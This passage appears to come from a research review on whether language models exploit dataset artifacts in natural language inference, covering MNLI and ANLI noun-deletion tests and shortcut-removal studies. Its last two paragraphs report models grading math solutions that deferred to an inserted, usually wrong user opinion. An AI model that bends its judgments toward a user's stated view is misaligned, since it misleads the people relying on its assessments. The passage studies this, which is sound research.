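A model prompted without fine-tuning on a dataset has less opportunity to learn that dataset's artifacts. Elazar and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-3. When they swapped the premise, GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its non-neutral MNLI answers with no examples in the prompt, 66.0% with one example of each label, and 62.0% with three, even though its ordinary accuracy improved. The examples may have taught it the artifacts, but Elazar and colleagues also consider that GPT-3 may have memorized MNLI.

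Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the memorization explanation on newer models. After nouns were deleted, the models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose hypotheses annotators wrote to fool strong models. Size made little difference on MNLI, where the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70%. For the open models, pairs whose premises appeared in the pretraining data were no easier to solve after the deletions than other pairs.

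They then built 368 new pairs, most of which combined a premise from recent Wikipedia text with a hypothesis written by a language model. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions, while others avoided its best-known clues. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead removed the function words that carry the clues, the models kept more of their performance on the other pairs. This is good evidence that large models can use MNLI's artifacts, but Srikanth and Rudinger's analogy still applies, because a model may use them only when the nouns are missing.

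A model's dependence on a candidate may also vary with how much of the model is fine-tuned. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of susceptibility to misinformation, removed shortcut features from the inputs of tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and their predictions seldom changed. The most notable exception was Qwen, where 11% of answers on one dataset changed when all its weights had been fine-tuned, but none changed when only its output head had been.

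The largest dependence in these newer tests was on a user's stated opinion, rather than on a training set's vocabulary. Matton and colleagues asked six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to grade math solutions, and added a sentence giving the user's opinion, which was usually wrong. Without fine-tuning, the models' average AUROC was 0.113, meaning they rated a random correct solution above a random incorrect one only 11% of the time. Removing the opinion raised the average AUROC to 0.619. When the same models distinguished attorneys from paralegals, removing references to gender raised the AUROC only from 0.762 to 0.785.

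A fixed rule inserted the opinions, so removing them changed nothing else, which makes this a cleaner test than one that rewrites natural text. The test doesn't establish whether using an opinion is legitimate. In this experiment the opinions were misleading by design, but the opinion of a user who is usually right about math is real evidence about whether a solution is correct.
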